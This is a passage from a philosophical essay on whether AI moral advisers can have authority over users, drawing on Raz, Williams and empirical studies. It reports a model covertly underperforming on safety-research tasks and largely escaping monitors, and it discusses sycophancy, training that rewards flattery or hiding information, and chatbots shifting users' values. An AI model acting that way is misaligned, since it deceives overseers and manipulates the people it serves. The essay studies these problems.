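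Queloz argues that moral truths are largely unsystematic. He follows philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Williams, who believed that there are many distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, but you may be right both that honesty requires you to tell a friend something and that kindness requires you to keep quiet. Whichever you do, you may reasonably regret what you gave up. Queloz quotes a 1978 essay in which Williams and David Wiggins denied that there was any "secret axiological ordering principle" for moral philosophers to discover.

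Queloz thinks a single person's values can conflict in this way too. So even if an AI knew how a woman had chosen between honesty and kindness on 99 occasions, it could not deduce what she should do on the hundredth. But a model with years of her messages might still predict what she will choose, just as a husband often can without supposing that his wife's values form a system. Queloz allows that an AI could learn to predict which considerations a user would find relevant, but he denies that it could decide for her how important each one is.

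Queloz discusses Kaleido, a language model that generates a hundred considerations about a given situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. It discards the less relevant and repetitive ones and indicates whether each of the others supports or opposes the act. Queloz thinks this can help people notice things they had overlooked. But GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training data, and Kaleido's relevance scores reflect roughly how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration in such a situation, not how much the friend's feelings matter to the person asking.

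A personalised model might come closer, but Queloz thinks the user would still have a question to answer herself. "What should I do?" can mean "What do the relevant considerations favour?", which somebody else can answer, or "Given all that, what am I going to do?", which only she can answer. Even if she resolves always to follow her AI, he points out, she must still decide when and how to act.

This does not rule out authority. A driver told by a police officer to turn left also has to decide to turn, and how sharply, but the officer can still have authority over her. Raz's pre-emption changes which considerations she should act on and leaves the acting to her. Queloz's example of someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting poses a more serious threat. Queloz suggests that the person discovers what is most important to him by deliberating, and that this may become determinate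 only as he deliberates. If so, there may be no right answer beforehand for an AI to know. It could still pick a career for him, as the chatbot picked a limit of two glasses for the man who wanted to drink less. But the drinker mainly needed a limit that wouldn't change, whereas most people want their career to reflect what they care about.

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, drew on Queloz's article to argue that if practical deliberation is so personal, we should prefer general AI advisers to personalised ones. A general adviser knows less about its user, but it makes it easier for her to see that she still has to make the decision. If it lists what is good and bad about each career, she can hardly mistake the list for her own choice. A personalised adviser might instead tell her that she is the sort of person who would choose philosophy, and she could accept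 this as a fact about herself without asking what mattered to her.

Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, developed her line of thought but replied that general advisers have fundamental limits too. If moral truths do not form a system, a general adviser cannot extrapolate from them any better than a personalised one can. To recommend something rather than just list considerations, it also has to rank values that have no agreed ranking. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the exchange as exploring how corrective techniques impose a "spurious systematicity" that conceals the problem. A personal adviser that removed every contradiction from its user's values would similarly make its advice consistent only by hiding a conflict the user really has. In another commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough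 Seas* (2025), Queloz warned that personalisation could also turn structural injustices into users' private challenges.

An internalist cannot accept Leuenberger's preference without qualification. An adviser with no information about its user's motives cannot identify her reasons, so on the internalist account it cannot have authority over her. But an adviser could use such information without telling her what she will conclude. For example, it could remind Alex that she once cancelled a holiday to look after her father, and let her decide what that shows.

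### An invitation to Toronto

Giubilini and colleagues mention an environmentalist who would have to fly to visit his family. Suppose he lives in Leeds and his mother, in Toronto, will turn eighty in October. A trade fair he attends every year is in Lisbon the same week. He has told his adviser that cutting emissions comes before everything except emergencies. But over the past three years he has flown to five trade fairs and only once to Toronto, and he phones his mother about once a month.

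If the adviser relies on what he says he values, it will tell him to stay at home and join the party by video. If it relies on his conduct, it will tell him to put his work first and go to Lisbon. He might reject both answers after deliberating. Suppose he has been going to trade fairs because he thinks his job depends on it, and then learns that his manager doesn't care whether he goes. He imagines missing the party and realises he would regret it for years. He also remembers he adopted his rule about flying during a quarrel with his brother, and had never considered applying it to his mother. He still cares about emissions, so he decides to fly to Toronto, stay for a month and work from there, and stop going to trade fairs.

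| What the adviser relies on | What it takes him to care about most | What it advises |
|---|---|---|
| **What he says** | Cutting emissions | Stay in Leeds and join by video |
| **What he does** | His work | Fly to Lisbon |
| **What he would keep after deliberating** | His mother, and emissions where he can cut them | Fly to Toronto and give up the trade fairs |

Another man might give the same answers and take the same flights, but decide after equally careful thought to keep his pledge and stay in Leeds. The adviser therefore cannot work out which values a user would keep after such thought by averaging what he says and does.

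Williams's text supports relying on what the man would conclude after deliberating. His stated principles do not settle what his reasons are, because people can be mistaken about their reasons. His conduct does not settle this either, because he flew to the trade fairs on a false belief about his job, much as the petrol drinker acted on a false belief about what was in the bottle. Both are still evidence about S, and the adviser should consider them.

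Strictly speaking, S is the mixture of motives he starts with rather than what he would keep after deliberating. It includes his love for his mother, his worry about his job and his wish to have been right in the quarrel. The adviser therefore cannot begin with an improved version of him. If nothing in his present S could lead him to care about emissions, the adviser could not count them among his reasons just because a better man would care.

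As with the nurse who was thinking of moving nearer to her father, the adviser could steer the man by what it asked him to imagine. It could describe both the birthday party and a village flooded by rising seas, but it would still have to choose how vividly to describe each and when to stop.

The adviser would also need a way to find out what he would conclude. It could simulate his deliberation from his data, but the best test of the simulation would be for him to think the matter through, and then he would no longer need to rely on the adviser. The adviser is more likely to have authority over choices he will never stop to think about, such as which bin to use or which eggs to buy. His values are fairly clear in these cases and the facts are tedious to look up, so he could let the adviser make dozens of these choices every week and still decide about Toronto himself.

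## Chatbots that give moral advice today: can users tell whether they are well served?

A man who lets a chatbot choose his recycling bins and his eggs may be well served only by luck. Under Raz's knowability condition, the chatbot has authority over him only if he could find out, by reasonable inquiry, that it meets Raz's other conditions for authority.

### Raz's argument and the case of Jane

Raz argued that the purpose of authority is to help people act better on their reasons by following its directives. They can do this reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what that authority has directed. Without such beliefs, they might still obey the right adviser, but only by chance, as they might if they picked a chatbot for its icon. Raz concluded that a supposed authority people could not know about would not serve that purpose, and so would not be an authority.

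Kirby sees a gap in this argument, because people can conform reliably to their reasons out of fear, without believing that whoever threatens them has any right to threaten them. Kirby suggests that Raz had in mind people who *intend* to act better on their reasons. Such people remain self-reliant when they obey, because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. This describes most chatbot users fairly well, since nobody punishes them for ignoring a chatbot's answer.

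Raz thought that how much inquiry we can reasonably expect of people depends on how much they stand to gain. In one of his examples, Jane's directives would help somebody, but finding this out would be too burdensome for that person. Raz held that Jane therefore has no authority over that person, who cannot tell her from all the people whose directives would do harm. Denying Jane authority may still seem unfair, since her directives are no worse for being hard to check.

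If checking became easier, Jane could gain authority without changing. Likewise, a chatbot could gain authority when somebody published a good test of it, and lose that authority when its maker replaced the tested model. Users would not have to run the test themselves. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that we all rely partly on testimony for most of our justified beliefs.

### Placani's objections

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can ever know that Raz's conditions are met. Her first objection distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In Michael Bratman's example, a man believes that a tall ladder is stable but will not act on this belief until he has checked, because a fall would be so bad. Placani argues that the normal justification condition supports only acceptance.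 If a woman does better by treating a chatbot's directives as binding, she has a practical reason to act as if it had authority, but that reason is not evidence that it really has authority.

Raz could reply that the claim that a user does better by following the chatbot is factual, and she can have evidence for it. If meeting his conditions is enough for authority, then evidence that the chatbot meets them is evidence that it has authority. Placani notes that Raz did not think his conditions were always sufficient, so where authority requires something more, this evidence is not enough to show that the chatbot has authority. But Darwall and Adams had already argued that authority requires something more, without relying on the distinction between belief and acceptance.

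Placani also points to cases in which nobody can say whether deciding rightly matters more than deciding for oneself. But an adviser has no authority in those cases anyway, so they make authority rarer but don't prevent us from knowing when an adviser has it.

Her last objection is more serious. Raz said that authorities help people conform to "right reason", but he never fully explained what this was, and people with different values and traditions will disagree about it. A directive also may not show which reasons the authority considered or how it weighed them. Placani adds a worry from the 2014 book *Judging Positivism* that Raz's conditions require people to keep assessing how well an authority serves them, while pre-emption requires them to stop acting on the reasons they would use to assess it.

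She considers the reply that people need to know only that an authority is well placed to get things right, not what the right answers are. She answers that they must be able to criticise an authority that fails, so they need some way to tell whether it has succeeded.

I think we should grant her this and supply the test.

A user can estimate how often an adviser is right by checking a sample of its directives after she has made the decisions, so she does not need to know the right answer to every question. Checking afterwards also eases the conflict with pre-emption, which governs how she acts at the time and does not forbid her to review the results later.

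If reasons are internal, "right reason" also has a definite meaning. It is whatever a person could reach by sound deliberation from her own motives. That helps with a problem Kirby raises about deep disagreement. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian political theory were true. His opponent John Rawls might inquire for years without coming to believe it, and so could never know that a libertarian government had authority over him. An adviser that served Rawls's internal reasons would work from what he already cared about, without having to convert him first, and he could in principle find out how well it did so.

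### Why neither satisfaction nor an answer key is enough

A user cannot easily tell whether the advice serves her well, because she has to compare it with her own motivational set, S, which she knows imperfectly. A client can check a pension adviser against the value of the fund, but there is no such figure for advice about a promise.

A user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot serves her well. The man in Williams's example who mistakes petrol for gin would be satisfied with an adviser that didn't warn him, until he drank. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked over a month to AI systems that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. The relationship-seeking systems improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others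 did. This benefit shrank with repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychosocial health. The experiment concerned companionship more than moral advice, but it shows how a user who judged the conversations by her mood after each one could overrate their benefit.

If our reasons depend on our own motives, checking a chatbot's advice against someone else's answers would not show whether it serves its user well. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas. A professional ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four duties applied to each possible response and saying which response was right. The program inferred a rule that fitted her judgements. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it approximated the one who had trained it. A patient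 who weighed the duties differently could find it a poor guide to her own reasons, even if it always agreed with the ethicist.

Averaging many people's opinions does not remove the problem. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. Even if the ratings had matched perfectly, they would have reflected what people think on average, and a particular user may have reason to do something else.

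In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar asks whether models can recognise and understand reasons, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He thinks the best models almost always give a more sensible answer than most people would. This makes it more plausible that a model could serve someone's reasons, though it could understand reasons in general and still misjudge that person's.

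Lazar and his colleagues also argue that training models to obey the rules that apply to them leads the models to press users to comply with rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. Users could easily miss this fault. Suppose a tenant asks how to get round a ban on drying clothes on her own balcony and receives a courteous, well-argued case for respecting it. She may not realise that the advice owes more to how the company trained the model than to anything she cares about. Such advice would violate Raz's dependence thesis.

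### An adviser far more able than its user

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains why a large gap in ability could make an adviser's track record useless. To judge a track record, people must compare what happened under the adviser with what would have happened otherwise. They can do this for a central bank. Most legislators could not set interest rates, but staff economists can help them see whether the bank has met its inflation target.

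The paper argues that two problems arise when the gap becomes radical. The adviser's interventions may change circumstances so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. The adviser may also be able to predict and influence how people measure its success. People could look for better measures, but perhaps only the adviser would understand how well any measure captured what they valued, in which case they would need its help to check whether it was serving them well.

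The paper is about a superintelligent AI with a role in government. The first problem is milder for a chatbot that advises one woman about her plans for August, because a trial could show roughly what she would have done without its advice. The second problem can arise even with modest systems. If a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings, its ratings may rise even if its advice does not improve. A very able model could make a good case for almost any option, so a good argument would be weak evidence that its advice is right. She has one advantage over the chatbot, because what she would conclude after sound deliberation is part of what makes an answer right for her. To use that advantage, she needs a method that the adviser does not control.

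Users can also get worse work from a model without being told. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model's output did not disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a model underperformed in this way on some moral questions, the user would see only a plausible answer.

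### Whether advice changes people's minds

Much of the research on AI moral advice measures persuasion. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT's advice sways people. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave each participant one of six of these answers and a version of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in the other version, pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

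Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who correctly identified their adviser and the advice. The advice influenced judgements in both versions of the dilemma, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made unadvised still differed according to the advice they had read.

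The experiment tested an early model on one famous dilemma, and the analysis left out more than half the participants. It is still relevant to whether users can tell if they are well served. The advice was assigned at random, so it had no connection with the S of the person reading it. People adopted it anyway and mostly took the result for their own opinion. So a user who agrees with a chatbot cannot infer that she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

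*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. It did not affect every decision, and judgements based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. The people most inclined to look for an authority may therefore have the most trouble resisting a bad one.

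### Whether people think the advice is good

Other experiments measure perceived quality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher. University undergraduates had written the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds that the model's advantage came from its style.

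*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a professional, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

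In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the model's release. Their pilot study had 187 participants, made up of members of the public, MBA students and a small expert panel of academics and clergy. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two without knowing the sources, they chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few experts to show a real preference.

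The main study measured trust, or at least which adviser people preferred, in 642 participants split into three groups. Those who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human adviser 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent for those who read both pieces of advice with their sources and 46.3 per cent for those who read the advice without the sources. People seem more willing to take moral advice from an AI after they have read some.

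But the raters in these studies were judging advice to somebody else. Suppose a man writes to the column about whether to lend money to his brother. A stranger can tell whether the reply is clear, humane and well argued, but not whether the man would, on reflection, care more about his savings or about being the one person his brother can turn to. Appiah could not tell either, beyond what the letter revealed. High ratings show that a model can write advice that people respect, but that advice could still serve the man's own reasons badly.

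In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues examined individual users' values more directly. They had 121 people in the US and UK complete a 21-item questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend's birthday party falls when the user needs to prepare a presentation. For a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because going would show that she cared. The second also recommended the party, but because it would help her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

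When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent of the time. This preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked them about using the advisers for new tasks. Participants could also decline to use any adviser, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, 27 per cent about letting one draft a message and 38 per cent about letting one act for them. People whose values were more sharply ranked were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or to let one draft a message.

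These are measures of preference and willingness to delegate. Park and colleagues inferred the "aligned" decision from the questionnaire, and participants might have decided otherwise if they had thought the dilemma through. In the replies, the same value could support going to the party or staying at home, so a user cannot conclude that a chatbot is serving her reasons just because it appeals to something she cares about.

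### Agreement, approval and regret

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises several studies of personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. In 2026 Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave more sycophantic advice than people recruited online did. They also found, in a further experiment, that sycophantic advice could make people less willing to act for others' benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer exposure could affect people's satisfaction with their social lives.

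Luettgau's study measured whether people reported acting on advice, and the experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim measured its effects on intentions and feelings. None of these measures shows whether the advice fit the user's reasons. A woman who becomes less willing to apologise to her sister may have been badly advised, or she may have had no reason to apologise. Sycophancy is a reason to distrust the advice in either case, because a sycophantic chatbot responds to what she says she wants at the time. Her reasons depend on what she would want after correcting her mistakes, and she consults an adviser partly because she might be making one.

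*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, comes closest to measuring conformity. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs were inaccurate, her value judgements were not authentically hers, or her actions did not fit her values. The petrol drinker would count as disempowered because of an inaccurate belief. The definition does not treat deference as harmful in itself, so it allows that someone could follow an adviser and be better off.

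Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, which concerned distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users treated the model as an authority. They called it "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it "you know better than me". Their requests covered money, relationships, daily routines and physical safety. Such complete submission would not by itself meet Raz's conditions. A user who believes that the AI always knows better also has less reason to check its advice.

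The tool mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because transcripts seldom show what users value or what they did next. In some transcripts, though, users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back and expressed regret, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Regret can be mistaken too, but it is some evidence that the message did not serve the sender's reasons.

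Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average rated conversation. *Who's in Charge?* allows that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer. Even so, a company that used these ratings to judge whether its chatbot served people well could easily reach the wrong conclusion, and so could a user who relied on her own ratings.

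### A trial for one person

Raz's condition compares how well a particular person does when she tries to follow an adviser with how well she does otherwise. The most direct test would be to choose at random, for each decision, whether she tries to follow the adviser. Doctors sometimes run such trials on a single patient to find out which of two drugs suits her better.

The woman who promised to look after her sister's children could test the chatbot on requests that relatives and friends make on her time. Suppose that about four requests a week leave her unsure what to do, and that she excludes any where a bad answer could cause serious harm. For each one, she writes down her options, rates the importance of the decision from one to five, and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the chatbot and tries to do what it tells her. If it lands tails, she decides as she otherwise would, which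 may include phoning a friend or treating the chatbot's answer as one opinion among several. She counts each decision under the side the coin landed on, even if she disobeyed the chatbot, because Raz's condition concerns *trying* to follow its advice.

It is harder to find out afterwards what she had reason to do. A month after each decision, a friend who does not know how the coin fell could collect the relevant facts as they stood at the time, including any she was unaware of. She would then reconsider the decision twice, a week apart, imagining each option from the point of view of everyone involved, and in a different order each time. If she reached the same answer both times, that answer would be a reasonable estimate of what sound deliberation from her S supports; otherwise, the decision would count as undetermined. Her score for each side of the coin would be the proportion of the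 remaining decisions, weighted by importance, in which she had done what she later judged best.

The chatbot should not help choose the decisions, collect the facts or describe the options, and she should not tell it about the trial, in case it behaves differently when tested. She would still remember what she chose and might be inclined to defend it, so two people who know her well could judge the same cases without knowing her choices. If their verdicts differed greatly from hers, she should trust the result less. At the start, she should also record what she cares about, because months of advice could change the values she uses to judge it.

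The length of the trial would depend on how much better she did by following the chatbot. The table assumes that all decisions are equally important and independent of one another, and that she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Right when not following | Right when following | Decisions needed | Time at four a week |
|---|---|---|---|
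| 60% | 90% | about 60 | 15 weeks |
| 70% | 85% | about 240 | 14 months |
| 79% | 85% | about 1,280 | 6 years |

The last two rows use the scores of the woman with 100 choices to compare following her adviser with deciding alone, and then with weighing its answers. She could find out in a little over a year that following it was better than deciding alone. She would need six years to find out that following it was better than weighing its answers, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then. Her adviser would be in Jane's position. Its directives would help her, but she could not discover this with reasonable time and effort, so on Raz's view it would have no authority over her.

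She could learn faster from other people's results. If a thousand users each ran the trial for a few weeks, their combined results could reveal even a small average advantage. But the chatbot might still serve some users badly, so she would need to know whether people who care about the same things she does did well by following it. She could not run the trial on a decision she will face only once, such as whether to have her father move in with her, and would have to rely on how the chatbot had served people like her.

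## An adviser that changes what its user wants

Following an adviser for months may change the motives by which a user judges its advice. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams remarked that imagination and other people's persuasion can change a person's motivational set, S, and that this matters for politics as well as for individuals.

Suppose a surveyor is determined in January to be promoted, partly because her parents went without holidays to pay for her training and she thinks she owes it to them to succeed. Every week she asks a chatbot how to divide her time. It often asks how tired she is and describes what an evening without work would be like. By October she cares far more about her free time than about promotion, and she has turned down the project that would have made her a candidate. Without the chatbot, she would have kept working in the evenings and had an even chance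 of promotion.

To compare the two outcomes, suppose she divides ten points between her aims. In January she gives eight to promotion and two to free evenings, and in October she reverses the two numbers.

| | Score by her January motives | Score by her October motives |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the chatbot:** no free evenings, 50% chance of promotion | 4 | 1 |
| **With the chatbot:** free evenings, no promotion | 2 | 8 |

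The chatbot failed her judged by the motives she had in January, but succeeded judged by those she has in October. The internalist service conception does not specify which S counts.

### Making people easier to serve

A natural way to apply Raz's normal justification condition is to judge each life by the motives of the person living it. By this measure, the surveyor who followed the chatbot scores eight. If she had never used it, she would have kept her January motives and scored four. If she had instead used a second chatbot that left her motives alone and raised her chance of promotion to 70 per cent by helping her prepare, she would have scored 5.6. The first chatbot seems to have the better claim to authority, but only because free evenings are easier to get than promotions.

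Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem mathematically. Most models of AI systems that serve people assume a fixed reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If the system aims for the highest total score over time, it maximises the sum of R(θₜ), where θₜ is her state at time t and R(θₜ) is the score she gives in that state to what happens at that time.

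In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. After three, his total is +100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for people who can have either of two sets of preferences and cannot change back from the second to the first. If a person's average long-run satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her preferences. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, attracts users at once and loses their trust only later.

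People's preferences do shift in experiments. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI for 28 days. The share who would rather take personal matters to an AI than to a human rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to discuss such matters, but barely changed among those assigned to other subjects. The first group may have learned that AI suited them, so the result does not show that anyone was badly served. But a company selling AI conversations would welcome this change whether or not it was good for users.

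In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could deliberately change people's moral judgements. They had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each participant discussed four of these acts with a chatbot instructed to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion. The first chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below, whatever the participant's reasons. Low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still present two weeks later, although participants had found the two chatbots equally convincing. The sample was small. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle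 when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

### Judging by earlier or later motives

We could stop an adviser from gaining authority in this way by judging it only by the motives its user had at the start. The surveyor's chatbot would fail that test. But the test would also hold people to motives they would do well to lose. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie had when he first used it. If Charlie approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

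The standard also leaves an adviser some incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An adviser that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Judging advice by the user's later motives allows people to grow, but it also counts any manipulation that leaves them content as good advice. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. This training can reward a model for flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Even without manipulation, later approval is weak evidence of good advice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an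 option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. People often consult an adviser because they are uncertain. The standard can also count good advice as bad. If a chatbot helped the surveyor win her promotion, and a religious conversion the next year made her despise ambition, the chatbot's advice would count as bad.

Perhaps both sets of motives should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Let w be the weight on the surveyor's January motives and 1 − w the weight on her October motives. Her life with the chatbot scores 8 − 6w, and her life without it scores 1 + 3w. The two are equal when w is 7/9, so the chatbot succeeds unless her January motives receive more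 than about 78 per cent of the weight. It is unclear who should set this weight, since she might choose a different one in January than in October. The chatbot also helped to produce her October motives.

Alternatively, Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If the surveyor could have only her January or October motives, the chatbot that raised her chance of promotion would pass, because it improves her score from 4 to 5.6 by the first set and from 1 to 1.4 by the second. The chatbot that changed her motives would fail. But this rule forbids any action that is worse than doing nothing by the preferences of even one self the adviser could create, including Bob the conspiracy theorist, so in many cases the system could do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues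 compared eight standards and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### Whether soundness separates persuasion from manipulation

Williams's account suggests another answer, because the surveyor's reasons in January include any she could have reached by sound deliberation from the motives she had then. If such deliberation could have led her to value her evenings, she already had a reason to protect them, and the chatbot helped her see it. If only lies or flattery could have changed her mind, she had no such reason.

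Sound deliberation excludes false beliefs, so we could not defend the chatbot's influence if it had wrongly told her that her firm promotes nobody under forty. Selective truth is harder to exclude. Suppose the chatbot described a dozen real, exhausted managers and never mentioned the contented ones. We could require that she still have her new preference after talking to some contented managers. This test calls for fuller information and imagination, without assuming anything about whether leisure is better than ambition.

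However, opposite outcomes might sometimes both pass this test. The result may depend on what the adviser asks the user to imagine, as with the nurse who was thinking of moving nearer to her father. If the surveyor had begun by picturing herself running the department, she might have kept her ambition whatever she heard afterwards. Her January motives would then support both outcomes, and the chatbot would have decided between them by choosing what to describe first.

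Adding requirements to what counts as "sound" deliberation creates other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of internalism are trivially true, such as the claim that a person would be motivated to do what she has reason to do if she were motivated to do everything she has reason to do. If sound deliberation just means deliberation that leads people to their real reasons, it cannot help us identify those reasons. The philosopher John McDowell's version refers to what an ideally virtuous person would be motivated to do, which is a standard from outside the surveyor's S.

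We might instead rely on users' own complaints. In *Who's in Charge?*, the instructions for detecting distorted values required evidence that a user attributed her regret or change of values to the AI. Signs of distortion included feeling "talked into" a moral position and later rejecting it. Such complaints are useful evidence, but users would not complain about the most successful manipulation.

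*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. To tell them apart, it must understand how the changes came about. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the system's influence on Bob could seem desirable if the numbers were the same but the story behind them were different. We therefore can't tell from the surveyor's January and October scores alone whether the chatbot manipulated her.

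Raz's dependence thesis supplies part of what is missing, because it concerns the grounds on which an adviser acts. The chatbot was responding to one of the surveyor's reasons if it described free evenings because she had said that she missed her friends, but not if it did so because its training had rewarded whatever left users content. We can draw this distinction without an external standard of what she should want, but she would probably need an independent auditor to tell her which explanation was true. If an adviser with no ulterior aim finds that she could soundly choose either option, it has no basis in her S for directing her toward one and should leave the choice to her.

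Internalism also has the uncomfortable consequence that her new love of leisure gives her reasons in October even if manipulation produced it, as long as it does not depend on a false belief. The chatbot that manipulated her might then serve those reasons very well and so seem to earn authority over her. She could resist if she also cared about not being governed by a manipulator, as most people presumably do, but the chatbot might have weakened that motive too.

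### Limits on how far an adviser may change someone

Kanwal and Tran built on the work of Carroll and colleagues by proposing limits on how a system may change people while trying to improve their lives. The system should not cause too much conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, and she should endorse what happened when she looks back. It should also not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

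They also limit the amount and speed of change. At each time t, the system calculates the distance Δₜ between the preferences it expects her to have under its guidance and those she would have under some baseline. The baseline could be no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The total of all the Δₜ must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δₜ may exceed a maximum δ.

The surveyor's chatbot might satisfy most of these limits. She is less torn in October than she was in January, approves of the change and believes nothing false. She gave up the project, but she might still have other chances of promotion. Whether the chatbot stays within the limits may therefore depend on the budget, B, and a strict budget would stop a good teacher as well as a manipulator. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other limits are possible and that designers must also commit to a view about which changes count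 as improvements. An internalist could let each user set her own budget, but her view of how much she should change may also change.

### Weakness of will

An adviser also has to recognise when a user's values have not changed, even though she says they have. Benjamin Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses this in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values she now professes. Lang's proposed adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and gives advice that should bring her closer to the second.

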